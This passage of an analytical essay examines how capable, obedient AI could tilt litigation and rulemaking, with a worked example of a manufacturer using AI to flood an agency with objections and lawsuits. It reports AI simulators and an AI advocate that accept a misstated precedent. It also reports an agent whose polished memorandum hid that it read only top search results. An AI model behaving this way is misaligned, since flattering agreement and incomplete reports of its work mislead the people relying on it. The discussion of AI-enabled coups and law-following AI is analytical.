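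*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that good benchmark scores don't show that a chatbot can help someone without a lawyer, because the benchmarks use facts a lawyer has already sorted. This objection hardly applies to a large company, whose lawyers would sort the facts. Benchmark scores are therefore a better guide to what AI can do for a powerful user like this than for most people now using it in court.

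### Predicting what a judge will ask

In the contest model, small advantages matter more when a party knows what the court already believes. Neal Katyal, who argued the 2025 tariff case *Learning Resources v. Trump* before the U.S. Supreme Court, described a tool that seems to be a step toward such knowledge. The company Harvey built it, and Katyal said he had trained it on 25 years of the justices' questions. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports Katyal's claim that the system predicted one of Justice Amy Coney Barrett's questions "almost verbatim." He also credited it with finding an "escape route" that would win over Chief Justice John Roberts (Bloomberg Government's *Katyal’s Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback*).

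Katyal chose which predictions to show, and a long enough list will usually include one that came true. *Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, tested the idea more systematically. The researchers gave AI simulators the facts of a case and the argument up to some point, then had them predict what a particular justice would say next. The best simulators touched on more than 60 percent of the legal issues the real justices raised, but at most 41 percent when the researchers compared the details. The simulators almost never asked hypothetical questions, which justices use to find out how far an advocate's rule would extend.

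The simulators were also far too agreeable. When an advocate switched to the opponent's side mid-argument, the simulators noticed less than a tenth of the time. Ho and Martin found the same weakness in an AI advocate. When a question misstated a precedent, the model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it, even though its answers in a replay of a case about TikTok included points that the government's lawyer had reached only after a judge pressed him.

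So obedience can make an AI a worse advocate. A company whose AI is too eager to please may never learn that its case is weak, and an alert judge or opponent could lead the AI into a damaging concession. Better training may fix this. Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who has argued before the Supreme Court, thinks AI will soon surpass the best human oral advocates, if it hasn't already (Unikowsky, in *Automating oral argument*).

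### Thousands of copies

Ho and Martin also asked a single agent, running on Claude Fable 5, to judge whether the White House's environmental council had properly answered objections when it rescinded a set of rules. The docket contained 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes the agent found the docket, downloaded more than 500,000 words of comments and wrote a memorandum with checkable citations. But it had looked at only the top ten results of each search, so it may have missed important objections. A reader of the polished memorandum would not have known this.

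A thousand copies could instead take 89 comments each and read everything. Teams of agents suit work like this, which splits into independent parts. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90 percent on its internal research test, though the team processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. Looking for mistakes in a 200-page regulation also splits easily, with one agent checking each obligation. A brief is harder to split because its parts have to support one theory of the case.

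Published tests of legal AI mostly measure one agent at a time, so claims about large teams of agents in court are still largely inference. The costs are easier to estimate. Muse Spark 1.3 Max scored 55.3 percent on Vals AI's test, at 59 cents and just over five minutes a question. A thousand copies could therefore answer 10,000 legal questions in under an hour for about $5,900. About 4,500 of the answers would be wrong or missing something essential, and the user wouldn't know which. If a lawyer spent an hour on each answer, checking all 10,000 would take about five years of working time.

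Copies could check one another, but they may share the same blind spots. Working longer may not fix the errors either. In Drozdov and colleagues' study, Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 steps per question and got 15.5 percent right, while Claude Opus 4.8 took 12 steps and did best. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show that a single model gains nothing from working longer. For now, checking limits how much a careful firm can send much more than drafting does. A firm willing to send weak arguments doesn't face that limit, though it risks sanctions in court.

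### Law-following AI and its limit

One proposed safeguard is to build AI agents that refuse to break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, in which an agent should reject illegal actions even when they would benefit whoever it acts for. The proposal draws on the law on people who act for others, which assumes that a human agent must obey the law whatever the employer wants, so the employer can't profit by having someone else do the harm.

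The proposal would close a gap in liability. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who hands a company over to AI agents and stops supervising them. The agents aren't legal persons, and a court may find it hard to hold the founder liable for what they do. Systems that followed the law would also refuse to file comments under stolen names, a practice found in several of the documented campaigns.

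But most of the conduct that worries people here is legal. Anyone may send an agency 500 objections or brief every member of a committee. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) acknowledges the general problem that an act can be harmless when a human does it but harmful when AI does it at superhuman speed or scale.

Some of the conduct is less clearly legal than it looks. A federal rule forbids filing court papers to harass an opponent, cause unnecessary delay or needlessly increase costs. A law-following system would have to refuse to write a motion if it had information showing that the motion had no other purpose. The principal could avoid a refusal by withholding the purpose, or by having each copy of the system write only one motion. A developer could look for patterns across all the copies that one client uses, but it would have to inspect confidential legal work, and OpenAI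 promises confidentiality to law firms that use Astra for Law.

Motives are also often mixed. A company may want delay and have a decent argument, and the law tends to give it the benefit of the doubt. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), an antitrust case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a lawsuit with an objectively reasonable basis is not a sham, whatever the plaintiff's motive. A more capable AI will find a reasonable basis more often, which would make a campaign of lawsuits more lawful but no less burdensome. Law-following AI would therefore permit more of it.

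Legislators could respond by regulating the total volume of submissions, as the British guidance does when it lets authorities consider refusing many related information requests from one campaign. A law-following system could then obey that limit like any other law, but someone would still have to decide how many lawful objections to allow.

### One regulation, contested everywhere

Suppose a federal agency proposes a stricter limit on the industrial solvent from the earlier examples, which would cost the manufacturer $60 million a year. The manufacturer has an obedient AI that is better at legal and persuasive writing than any human, and uses it to contest the rule at every stage.

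It begins with comments. As in the earlier example of information capture, the AI finds 500 separate objections, some of them to real errors, and the agency needs 8,000 more staff hours than planned to answer them all. That would take ten staff more than five extra months if each had 150 hours a month for the work. The old limit stays in force meanwhile, so the delay saves the manufacturer about $27 million even if the agency rejects every objection. An agency could avoid the delay if its own AI made answering five times faster.

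The AI can criticise the existing toxicology, but it can't produce new data without experiments. A standard study of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats requires dosing the animals for two years, however well the study is designed.

Intelligence helps the manufacturer much less when it wants to sue in several courts after the agency issues the rule. When opponents challenge the same rule in more than one federal appeals court within ten days, a judicial panel picks one of those courts at random and the others send it their cases. Each court counts once in the draw, so filing 50 petitions in one court is no better than filing one. If the manufacturer and its allies file in five courts they like and an environmental group files in one other, they have a five in six chance of getting a court they chose. To file in that many courts, the manufacturer needs allies whom the rule harms and who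 are entitled to sue in those places, which takes money and contacts more than clever drafting.

The chosen court normally limits each main brief to 13,000 words and hears the lawyers for less than an hour. A superhuman advocate would have to stay within those limits, but it might use the words and time better than any human could, which could decide a close case. The manufacturer also doesn't gain from a slow ruling at this stage, because the new limit usually applies during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

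Information requests have fewer limits. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records and sue if the agency misses the legal deadline. The manufacturer's AI could draft hundreds of requests about the solvent, each reasonable on its own. At $405 to file each case, the manufacturer could bring 100 lawsuits over late replies for $40,500. The agency can charge commercial requesters for searches, and a judge can combine similar cases, but the staff who search for the records may also have to answer the 500 objections.

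The manufacturer also sends each official involved a tailored brief. The AI works out from speeches and past decisions that one cares about small businesses and another about laboratory methods. In experiments on the public, such personalisation made messages little more persuasive, and legislators discount what lobbyists tell them even when the argument is good. A brief that correctly identifies an error in an official's own analysis might be more persuasive, since the official can check it without trusting the sender.

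Finally, the manufacturer can ask Congress to overturn the rule. Overturning it takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes the resolution. The AI can draft the resolution and identify the members most likely to waver.

| Step | What more intelligence improves | What it can't get round |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Number and quality of objections | Time and money for new data |
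| Lawsuits over the rule | Arguments, answers to judges | Standing, the random draw, word limits, judges' time |
| Information requests | Number and precision of requests | Search fees, combined cases |
| Briefs to officials | Fit with each official's doubts | Trust, officials' time |
| Congress | Drafting, choice of targets | Votes, the president's signature |

The manufacturer gains most from the comments, because no rule limits their length and delay itself benefits the company. Officials' limited time restricts how much the AI can persuade them, but it also makes them easier to overwhelm, because the 500 objections use up that time.

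A neighbourhood group with the same AI could check the objections and point out the bad ones for a few thousand dollars, which would help the agency a good deal. But the group would have less money at stake than the manufacturer, so it would probably still put in less effort.

### Whether institutions will adapt

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments have served their people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can supply these, governments have less reason to serve their people, even if nobody seizes power and every AI system obeys its user. If the argument holds for regulation, no single rule would matter much, but over decades each small victory would leave the owners of the most AI better placed to win the next.

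Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry about a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Someone who wants to abuse an institution has usually needed many people to go along, and AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those people. The paper also warns about exclusive access to the best systems. In the contest model, one-sided access produces the most undue influence, so this warning applies to courts and agencies even if nobody attempts a coup.

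Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread more as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that it will change society over decades because organisations adopt new methods slowly, and that what a system can do differs from the power people give it. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments with champion debaters make this prediction look less safe, but they don't refute it, because participants could change their opinion about a policy without giving anything up. The worked example supports the distinction between ability and power, because votes, standing and the random draw stay out of the AI's reach.

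Slow adoption of AI is less reassuring when the institutions themselves are slow to adopt it. The pro se share of federal civil suits rose by almost half in two years. Ho and Martin cite a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges in which only 22 percent used AI weekly or daily and about 20 percent banned it from their chambers. Justice Clarence Thomas said of AI, "I don’t even know what that is", according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026).

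Judges who use AI tend to choose the tools built into legal databases, which can be much worse than general ones. Researchers asked two AI tools to list every federal crime in the US Code. The survey tool in Westlaw, a leading legal database, found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and listed 121 that don't exist.

Courts could catch up cheaply. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer attached a 43-page survey of officials whom the president can't freely dismiss. His staff presumably spent days on it. A Stanford system repeated the search in under an hour, finding 93 percent of the officials Breyer had listed and at least eight more who seemed to qualify. Ho and Martin propose that the judiciary run its own secure site where judges can compare leading models. Stanford runs such a site for nearly 40,000 people with a handful of staff, and the models cost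 tens of thousands of dollars a month.

A court-run site would also deal with a form of influence over judges that litigants can't get by filing a brief. A judge who tests reasoning on a commercial chatbot may leave a record of it with the company, and AI companies are now frequent litigants. Ho and Martin want contracts that prevent a company from keeping those records, or from recognising judges and giving them a different product.

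Brookings objects to describing public comment as an "arms race" because agencies are meant to welcome comments. If AI helped people replace form letters with accounts of how a rule would affect their own work, agencies would learn more. They would also need a way to tell true accounts from invented ones.

Other adaptations need no AI. Under a 1958 rule, the appeals court that received the first petition kept the case. Lawyers exploited this by stationing colleagues with open telephone lines at the agency and the courthouse, so that they could file within seconds of a decision. In 1988 Congress replaced the race with the random draw among appeals courts, which required no new judges and hardly any money.
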